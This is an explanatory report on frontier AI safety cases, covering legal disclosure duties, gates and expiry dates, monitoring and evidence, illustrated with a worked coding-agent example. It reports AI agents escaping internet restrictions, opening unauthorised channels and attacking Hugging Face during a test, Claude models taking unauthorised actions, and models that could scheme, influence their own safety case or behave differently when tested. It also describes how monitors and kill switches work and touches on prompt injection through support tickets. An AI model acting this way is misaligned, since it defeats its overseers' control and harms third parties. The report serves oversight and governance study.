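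DeepMind had published an argument that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The team found that this claim did not apply to the robot company's use of the model. DeepMind had made the claim for use inside Google, where it could assume that Google's oversight was working, but the robot company would get the model without that oversight. The team took "severe harm" to mean damage of more than $1 billion, a hundred times what the robot company could accept. DeepMind's staff and outside reviewers had also recorded doubts that nobody had resolved.

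The team therefore had to write most of a new case. They widened the system to include the software development process and the robots' surroundings, and they added controls such as monitoring of the generated code. No new model version could merge code until someone had repeated the validation. Even so, they ended up changing the imaginary chief executive's decision from whether to approve the agent for use to whether to invest in building the controls and collecting evidence about them. The exercise cannot show that the controls would work, because nobody built them, but it does give a fair idea of how much work a builder must do when its supplier offers no usable guarantee.

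The automotive model will probably fit AI only in part. The supplier of a steering sensor can list nearly everything that matters about its few connections. A language model accepts any text and can operate almost any tool, so its supplier can't foresee every assumption on which its claim depends, but can at least state which conditions it tested.

### A claim that fails when the builder adds a tool

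Suppose a payroll firm builds a product on version 4.1 of the coding agent. Its supplier promises at most one completed breach of permissions per 100,000 tasks. Behind this figure lie two others, which are invented like the rest of the example. The model attempts a forbidden action in 1 task out of 500, and the permission checker misses 1 attempt in 200. The rate of completed breaches is then

1/500 × 1/200 = 1/100,000.

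The payroll firm adds a tool that lets the agent read and answer customers' support tickets. The tool runs on the firm's server with its own access token, so its actions never pass through the permission checker. Assume that the model attempts forbidden actions as often as before, and that a tenth of the attempts now go through the new tool, where nothing stops them. The rate becomes

1/500 × (9/10 × 1/200 + 1/10 × 1) ≈ 1/4,800.

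That is about 21 times the promised rate, although the model is the same. The actual rate is probably even higher, because strangers write support tickets, and one of them could hide instructions in a ticket that lead the model to attempt more forbidden actions.

The supplier's claim excludes new tools, so it no longer applies to what the payroll firm is selling, although it has not become false. If the firm repeats the figure to its customers, it is making a false claim of its own. Routing the new tool through the checker would be sensible, but it would not restore the guarantee immediately. The supplier built the checker to judge file changes and commands, so somebody would first have to test whether it recognises a message that discloses one customer's salary data to another.

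The supplier could have made the mistake easier to avoid by stating the assumption in a form that a builder can check. For example, if the supplier had written "Every action of the agent passes through the permission checker", the firm could have listed its tools and looked for any that bypass the checker. "Customers must integrate the agent responsibly" would not have helped, because it gives no specific condition to check.

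### What the law lets outsiders rely on

A builder can try to write a guarantee into its contract, but most users and the public depend on what the law requires developers to disclose. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original was not specific enough, and the amendment aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports.

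The three laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table lists large developers' duties, taken from the California and New York texts and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
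|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | As in California | As in California |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, if the state agrees to the schedule | The same, if the state agrees to the schedule |
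| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor | No duty | No duty | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

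Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers sell across the country. But the standard is narrow. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The promise about the coding agent's permissions concerns much smaller harms, so a customer whose files the agent deleted would find little help in any of the three laws.

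Even for catastrophic risks, the laws give outsiders more reason to trust a developer's honesty than the truth of its claims. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about such risks, but allow false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The penalties also seem light, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The penalty clauses mention only large developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

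These provisions leave enforcement to the state, so people who suffer harm cannot sue under them. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes one exception in California, where safety employees can sue over retaliation. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. A developer could make that argument against a builder that had added a tool, so a builder would do well to record the assumptions it was given and how it checked them.

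The Illinois audit will give outsiders a second opinion on the developer's compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework, and must assess its internal controls. The audit's scope is limited, because a developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it faithfully could pass. To protect independence, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

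In the European Union, the corresponding document is the model report under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories give the report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the Act to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

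OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to answer to both California and the EU. For each model the framework covers, the company documents in a report why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, it reassesses them and updates the report as appropriate. More training or a serious incident could provide such grounds. For its most capable models, the company also decides every six months whether an update is due. It will skip the update if, for example, the model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

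The most useful part of the file for a company that builds on the model would be the conditions under which the justification fails. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or similar reports, but it doesn't specifically promise to publish those conditions. Some of the standards are also unfinished. For example, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, exploratory and sets no risk levels for it. The details of how it approves a release are in the Preparedness Framework.

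A federal law could let officials act earlier. In October 2026, Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The damage thresholds resemble those in the state laws, but the regulator could use a developer's evidence to prevent harm as well as punish false statements. The bill remains a proposal. In late November, Tam wrote that none of the mandatory federal schemes before Congress had become law and that the administration preferred voluntary safeguards.

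### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The best evidence may be a set of test questions that describe the hardest steps. Publishing the questions would inform attackers, and future models might learn the answers in training. A developer may also want to hide an embarrassing result, and a reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell which motive was behind it.

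All three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state in confidence, and these are exempt from public records requests, so the public learns least about the models that developers use only internally.

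In Illinois, the auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises, take no notes and sign a confidentiality agreement. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers of the published version should at least learn who carried out the audit, how they did it and what kind of information they saw.

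This arrangement has a weakness in its last step, because the developer redacts the report on itself. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law that contains the redaction rules, so it could object to an unjustified redaction. But the law entitles state officials only to the redacted report, so they may have to accept the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

Companies that build on a model have less access to evidence than auditors do. None of the three laws entitles them to any unredacted evidence, though they may need it more than the public does. A supplier could show its business customers the relevant tests under a confidentiality agreement, but small customers are unlikely to have the bargaining power to insist on this.

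### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

People can have access to a safety case without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues argued in August 2026 that a well-written case used to be decent evidence of understanding, since someone had to understand the system to write it. They think this is less true now that developers work under great time pressure and AI tools can produce coherent documents that no person has thought through. A coding agent inside a company might influence the safety case about itself, for example by making the argument too complicated for reviewers to follow.

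They propose to assess the decision-maker's understanding as part of the case. The experts first prepare an "Understanding Basis", made up of the safety case and some additional analyses. In one analysis, they look for simplifications that are strictly false and judge whether these are true enough for the decision. In another, they compare the case with outside knowledge. In the trial with the robot company, the team compared its case with guidance on human employees who turn against their employer, and realised it had overlooked that an AI agent might influence staff.

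The person who decides then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement". It must cover the safety argument, the system in its setting, the consequences of the decision, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. On each subject, the person should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in plain words, predict how the case would change if some evidence weakened, raise plausible objections, and say what would need revising. Suggested tests include defending the case without help from an AI and responding to convincing but flawed automated reasoning.

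No chief executive can master every detail, so the proposal lets the decision-maker trust an expert on a point, but they must say so and justify that trust. A register lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on each item. For the coding agent, a board member can safely leave the checker's internal workings to the engineers, as long as she knows how often it fails. But she also needs to know that the promised rate assumes every action goes through the checker, because otherwise she might approve a new tool that bypasses it.

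The evidence for the method is still thin. Barrett and colleagues report that preparing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on, which is encouraging. But nobody has taken the tests they designed, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions. The trial also had no comparison group, and Bloomfield, who devised the underlying method, co-wrote the paper. Barrett and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that a chief executive may defer to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. The executive then needs some way to judge whether the whole chain deserves trust.

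The register seems worth adopting now, since it takes an approver perhaps an afternoon and may expose a dangerous gap. Formal tests for executives need more evidence first, because a company could coach its board to pass them, just as it might polish a safety case to satisfy a reviewer.

### The coding agent's relying parties

The company can now fill in the relying-party field of its record.

| Relying party | Decision | What the company shows them | What they can do if the claim is false |
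|---|---|---|---|
| The company's release board | Whether to release version 4.1 | The whole safety case, including every recorded doubt | Withdraw the version or remove a tool |
| Firms that build on the agent | Whether to use it in a product, and with which controls | The claim, its assumptions and the rate of blocked attempts; detailed test results in confidence | Disconnect the agent, and claim damages if the contract includes the guarantee |
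| Professional developers | Which projects and permissions to give the agent | One page with the claim, its exclusions and its end date | Revoke permissions, report the breach and ask for a refund |
| A consumer-protection authority | Whether the company's advertising misleads buyers | The full case on request, in confidence | Investigate, and take legal action where the law allows |
| People whose data the agent can reach | None, because others decide for them | A public summary and an address for complaints | Complain to the company or the authority |

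Builders need to know how often the company's checker blocks forbidden actions, because that is roughly how often the agent would break its permissions if a new tool bypassed the checker. The company might prefer not to share this figure, since one blocked attempt in 500 tasks looks much worse than one breach in 100,000.

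## When the claim must be shown, and when it lapses

The payroll firm's customers can rely on the claim about the coding agent only if somebody has shown it before they start using the product, and only while the evidence still describes the agent they have. A safety case therefore needs gates and a validity period. A gate is a point in development or release that the developer may not pass until it has shown a claim. The validity period is how long people may rely on the claim before the developer must show it again.

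### From the drawing board to the periodic review

British nuclear operators write their safety cases in stages. Before construction, the operator argues from drawings, calculations and experience with similar plants that the design will be safe. Before operation, it adds measurements from tests of the installed equipment and explains any difference from the design. Once the reactor is running, the operator reviews the whole case, normally every ten years, because parts age and standards rise. Operators of British offshore platforms must carry out a thorough review at least every five years.

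At each gate, the operator shows what it can and commits to showing the rest later. Before construction, it can calculate how much water an emergency pump must deliver, but it can only promise to measure whether the installed pump delivers that much. The early gate is still worthwhile because changes are easier to make then. An engineer can move a pump on a drawing in an afternoon, but moving it in a finished reactor building could take months.

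The table applies the same idea to a frontier model.

| Stage | Decision | Evidence that can exist | What the developer can only promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whether to start | Results from earlier and smaller models, the training plan, and tests of the computers' security | To test the model at set points and stop if it crosses a stated limit |
| During training | Whether to continue | Tests of checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) and monitoring records | To repeat the tests on the finished model |
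| Internal use | What access staff may give the model | Tests of the finished model and supervised trials | To build and test the safeguards against outside attackers |
| Release | Whether to release, to whom and with which tools | Attacks by hired testers on the complete system, and records of internal use | To watch for attacks that the testers missed |
| After release | Whether to continue, restrict or withdraw | Incident reports and monitoring of real use | To show the claim again before it expires |

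Unlike a reactor under construction, which cannot melt down because it has no fuel, a partly trained model can already act. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, and many of these tasks require it to run programs. A safety case that first appears at release therefore comes too late for anything the model does during training.

Testing causes a similar difficulty. Developers test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, often with safeguards switched off to see its full abilities. They have to make the test safe before they know the answer. Older industries have had this problem too, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test in 1986.

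### One case or several

Researchers disagree about how to fit safety cases to these stages. Clymer and colleagues attach the case to a "deployment window", the period of deployment that their top-level claim covers. The argument must hold throughout the window, even as the system learns or the developer modifies it. Extending the window requires a new assessment by the regulator. During the window, auditors investigate whether the case still holds and revoke the certification if new evidence invalidates the case. Clymer and colleagues include internal deployment, such as using a powerful model to automate AI research or testing it in a less secure environment than before. They do not address training decisions, although they think their method could be adapted to them.

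Hilton and colleagues (2025) divide the work into separate cases. Feakins and colleagues describe one of these as a "pretraining safety case", which covers the first phase of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Separate cases are attractive because the people deciding at each stage get a short document about the decision they must make.

Feakins and colleagues want a single case that the developer starts at the design stage and keeps up to date until it retires the system. In their view, a case written for release shows mainly that the developer looked for problems and found none. In aerospace, they argue, systems are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. An AI developer could similarly change its pretraining methods to limit what a model learns about chemical and biological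 weapons. It could also decide, before building a new type of model, whether better performance justifies reasoning that people find harder to read. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting the case by stage because the stages affect one another and nobody may end up assessing the whole.

The aerospace comparison is only partly convincing, because an engineer can predict an engine's behaviour from its design far better than an AI developer can predict a model's behaviour from a training plan. Careful early decisions therefore provide less assurance for AI, and the safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

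An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is a good test of the three proposals because the harm came before any release. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards when they got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They set up unauthorised channels to communicate with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack by then.

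Under the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, OpenAI would have needed a safety case for this evaluation if the test environment was less secure than earlier ones, but not necessarily if the evaluation was a routine repeat in the usual environment. Any safety case would have had to justify its assumptions about the setting, including the assumption that the agents could not reach the internet, which proved false.

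A separate pretraining case would have come too early to help, because nobody could have known then how capable the agents would be or which safeguards the testers would relax. A separate case for the evaluation would have been more useful. However, the agents exploited weaknesses in research infrastructure that several projects shared, and people who write separate cases can each assume that someone else has covered the shared infrastructure.

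The single safety case that Feakins and colleagues recommend would have included both the evaluation and the shared infrastructure. But a document that the developer can update at any time doesn't stop anyone from starting a test, so someone with the power to refuse the test still has to review the document beforehand.

The incident is therefore a reason to prefer one continuing argument with several gates, including one before dangerous tests. The nuclear industry does something similar, since each stage report is part of one developing case. The objection to splitting is strong when different teams write their cases independently, but weaker when only the gates are separate. None of the three arrangements would have guaranteed a better outcome, because a reviewer who wrongly believed that the isolation worked would have approved the evaluation.

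### OpenAI's gates

OpenAI's safeguard requirements depend on how capable a model is. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High-capability model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical-capability model as one that could create unprecedented new routes. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High-capability model without sufficient safeguards. For a Critical-capability model, it must also have safeguards during development, which the full framework requires "irrespective of deployment plans".

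OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the gate for development didn't apply. The first model it classed as Critical was Astra, in September. The rule is partly circular, because OpenAI learns whether a model is Critical by testing it, and the testing may itself be dangerous. OpenAI seems to have learned this. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes the company as writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

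After the incident, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until smaller runs and evaluations had provided "more evidence of alignment". The hold was effectively a gate, although outsiders could not tell how much more evidence would be enough. OpenAI started the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

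On 20 September a configuration error gave an OpenAI model in training limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this was the company's second pause in three months, and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

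During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published the guidelines in which it called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. The Indian Express summarises the three areas the guidelines cover.

- **Alignment training.** The developer reviews the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalises models that exploit flaws in a task instead of solving it. It tracks how often models recognise that they are being tested, and sets limits that block further progress. Automated graders do not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it.
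- **Containment.** The developer attacks its own sandboxes with checkpoints from the training run, then closes the gaps it finds. It also attacks every service that the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for harmful actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run. The developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.

The guidelines also cover how people make the decision. The blogger thezvi lists approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, as well as "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The developer must be able to pause a run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

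Before a run continues, a reviewer can check some of these items, such as whether anyone has attacked the sandbox and what they found. Others, including the promise to pause after an alert, concern future conduct. The guidelines also do not extend past RL training to internal or external deployment, so they could not replace a safety case for the model's whole life.

thezvi thinks that full adoption would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto as well. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This last suggestion seems right, because a model that fails to leave its sandbox once may succeed the next time.

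In November, OpenAI extended its account to cover internal and external deployment. IT之家 reports that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training as part of its safety-case process, and accepts that this will slow releases. Once a model is used internally, staff can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. This is a good reason for a separate gate between training and internal use.

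CIOL reports that OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent. Each job needs permission from a central system, Control Room, before the model can produce more output, and a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. The Insider adds that if Control Room fails during frontier research, models produce no output until it is working again. The system can prevent a stop order from being forgotten or ignored, but it does not strengthen a weak safety case. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or said how often it has stopped a job.

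OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies across the industry demonstrate adequate safeguards every time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the next threshold. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it.

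### Anthropic's reports, pauses and delays

Anthropic previously pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Next Web describes the change as weakening the company's safety pledge.

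The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and on Risk Reports, which Anthropic published in February and August 2026. Dated reports let readers follow changes in the company's assessment, such as the higher misalignment rating in August. They work like the periodic review of a nuclear plant. But they can't replace a gate, because the company can report a rising risk without delaying any work.

The best argument for dropping the pledge is that if one careful company pauses, less careful ones may overtake it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes a broader version of this argument. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. However, a company is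 least likely to have a comfortable lead when competition is fiercest, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic nevertheless paused some training environments after Claude models took unauthorised actions, so that it could install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave each reassigned team security criteria to meet.

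At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay at the earliest stage in the table above, postponing pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to run it. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing its models.

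Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and restricted internal use of another while testing continued. The company will extend the training delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, and it comes when changes are still easy to make. But Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied, so if training begins in January, outsiders cannot tell from that how much has improved.

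A third measure is a waiting period before a company uses a new AI model to improve later ones. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days. Amodei wants legislation to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that humans cannot control.

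A waiting period guarantees time for tests but not a good result. The model can go into use after the 14 days even if researchers spent them on other work. The wait would be a proper gate if Anthropic listed the tests that staff must finish and the results that would keep the model out of use.

### Expiry dates, triggers and live indicators

A claim can become unreliable even after a developer has passed every gate. An expiry date catches slow changes that no single event reveals, such as attackers gradually learning a system's weaknesses, while a trigger catches sudden ones. OpenAI uses both for its model reports under EU rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists new integrations that increase risk as a reason to revise a report, in addition to the six-monthly check. A new integration is the kind of change that invalidated the coding agent's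 guarantee at the payroll firm.

A date or trigger has little effect unless the developer also states what happens next. A claim could expire on 1 June, for example, and the product could still be on sale unchanged on 2 June. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents don't solve this, because a developer can report a breach within 72 hours and keep relying on the safety case that failed to predict it. Feakins and colleagues cite an old complaint by Tim Kelly about "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody opens once the system is in service. They also criticise AI researchers who assume that testing can stop once a developer has presented one convincing case.

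To keep its safety case from being filed away and ignored, a developer can connect it to live indicators, which are measurements taken continually while the system runs. For each claim, the developer records which measurement supports it and the limit beyond which a reading would undermine it. If a reading crosses that limit, the claim loses its support, and so does every higher claim that depends on it. The developer then has to investigate, restrict the system or stop it until the developer can show the claim again.

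OpenAI's monitoring rule after the July incident is one such indicator, although OpenAI uses it to control activity, not to rewrite a document. Help Net Security reports that software inspects a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Automated investigators then examine anything suspicious. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

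The rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, since work stops while the answer is uncertain. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The rule also protects only against problems the monitor can detect, so a developer still needs periodic reviews to check whether it is measuring the right things.

### When the review takes longer than the next release

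Developers may replace a model before outside reviewers finish assessing it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its alignment work and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team that tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for a fictional robot company spent twelve weeks on it.

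Releases follow one another much faster. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Sambad English reported that the company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but shelved the newer model. If a company released a model every seven weeks, a four-month review that began on release day would end after two more releases.

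One remedy is to begin the review during development. OpenAI's agreements partly do this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Apollo will have access to unreleased models. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether models have tried to do so in internal use. Reviewers who see problems at this point can influence a decision that is still open. But the assessments end in reports, and OpenAI has not promised to hold a release until a report is ready.

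Reviewers could also examine only what has changed since the last version. This works well for parts the developer keeps, such as a sandbox or a permission checker, but less well for the model. An engineer who replaces a valve can usually trace which other parts depend on it, whereas additional training may change a model's behaviour on seemingly unrelated tasks. Even an unchanged sandbox needs new tests if the new model is better at finding ways out.

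The remaining option is to release less often. thezvi argued in September that the release cycle had become too fast and that companies could skip a version. This is probably the most costly remedy for a developer, but a hospital or a bank may get more value from one fully reviewed version that stays in place for six months than from three newer versions without that review.

### The coding agent's gates and expiry

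The company can now add the gate and expiry fields to its record. The first gate reflects the July incident, because the agent could exceed its permissions during the tests meant to show that it stays within them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gate: before tests with real tools | A security team that did not build the test computers has tried to reach the internet and other company systems from them, and has failed. |
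| Gate: before staff use the agent | Every tool sends its actions through the permission checker. In tests, the agent attempts a forbidden action in at most 1 in 500 tasks, and the checker misses at most 1 in 200 attempts. |
| Gate: before release | The company has shown the promised rate of 1 breach in 100,000 tasks for the finished version 4.1. |
| If evidence is late | The version waits. A promise to supply the evidence later does not open a gate. |
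| Expiry | Six months after release, or earlier if the company changes the model, the tools or the permission checker |
| Triggers for suspension | More than 2.4 blocked attempts per 1,000 tasks in any week; more than 75 misses in the monthly test of the checker; a published attack that works; or a confirmed breach that exposes passwords or destroys work |
| After expiry or suspension | The company stops advertising the claim, tells builders within a day, and switches off the affected tool until it has shown the claim again. |

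The first trigger uses blocked attempts because the company can count them automatically, although the breaches that matter are the ones its checker missed. At 10 million tasks a year, the agent handles about 192,000 a week. If it attempts a forbidden action in 1 task out of 500, the checker should block almost 2 attempts per 1,000 tasks, or about 380 a week. If tasks are independent, chance alone would almost never raise the weekly rate to the limit of 2.4 per 1,000. A stricter limit of 2.1 would suspend the claim about one week in seven even when nothing had changed.

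Under the looser limit, the number of attempts could rise by a fifth without setting off the trigger, and completed breaches would then reach about 1 in 83,000 tasks, more than the company promised. The company could close this gap by improving the checker until it misses only 1 attempt in 250. Breaches would then stay within the promised rate even if attempts reached the limit.

The number of blocked attempts can also mislead. If attackers find a way past the checker, it will block fewer actions, and the company might mistake the drop for good news. The record therefore includes a monthly test in which staff feed 10,000 forbidden actions to the checker on an isolated computer. At the expected rate, it will miss about 50. If its miss rate has doubled, it will miss about 100 and almost certainly exceed the limit of 75. However, staff can only test kinds of attack they already know, so the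 checker could miss a new kind without the test revealing it.

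## Evidence, confidence and recorded doubts

Suppose testers give version 4.1 of the coding agent 3,000 tasks and it never exceeds its permissions. The company wants to open its release gate based on that result. A reviewer would first ask who ran the tests, why success on these tasks should predict success on customers' tasks, and whether 3,000 tasks are enough.

### Evidence about the product and about the process

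Product evidence is about the system itself and includes test results, red-team reports and monitoring records. Process evidence is about how people built and checked the system. For the coding agent, it might show who reviewed changes to the permission checker, or whether the testers reported to the manager who wanted to ship.

Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. A company can follow every procedure and still produce an agent that deletes files. Good test results can also mislead if the process behind them was poor. The testers may have run last month's version, or engineers may have trained the agent on the test tasks until it passed, and the score would look the same.

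In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that capability tests describe a model at one moment and cannot justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the process and the organisation. They add that the aviation, car, nuclear and medical device industries never treat product testing as sufficient on its own.

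Older industries also have standards that specify how much process evidence a developer should collect. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lists 71 objectives, including that the tests cover every high-level requirement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

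Careful design and a careful process probably both provide less assurance for an AI model than for an aircraft. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) warn that it may be impossible to find reasons to believe the claims about a machine-learning system, because such systems lack the structure and design that could provide those reasons.

### From a test result to a claim

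Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test result "merely data" until someone connects it to a claim. They do this in two steps, first with a "measured" claim that states what the testers observed, then with a "useful" claim that states what the observation means for safety. For the coding agent, the measured claim might be "In 3,000 tasks, our log-reading script found no forbidden action", and the useful claim might be "The agent completes a forbidden action in at most 1 in 100,000 of our customers' tasks".

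For the test results to support the safety claim, the company has to argue that the test tasks resemble customers' work and that the script recognises forbidden actions. It also has to argue that the agent behaves the same way outside tests, even though some models can distinguish tests from real use.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate how this step can fail with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. Armouring the fuselage because it had more holes would have been a mistake, because the figures came only from planes that had made it home. Those planes had survived heavy damage to the fuselage, while planes with heavy damage to the engines had probably crashed. Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the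 engines. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted breaches only in sessions that customers finished, since a customer whose files had just disappeared might well have quit.

The outside review of DeepMind's case illustrates how much support can be lost between a claim about test performance and a claim about deployment. DeepMind had tested its model for stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. The reviewers asked whether the tasks measured stealth, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They found that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment, which is the claim a decision-maker needs.

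### How much clean tests can show

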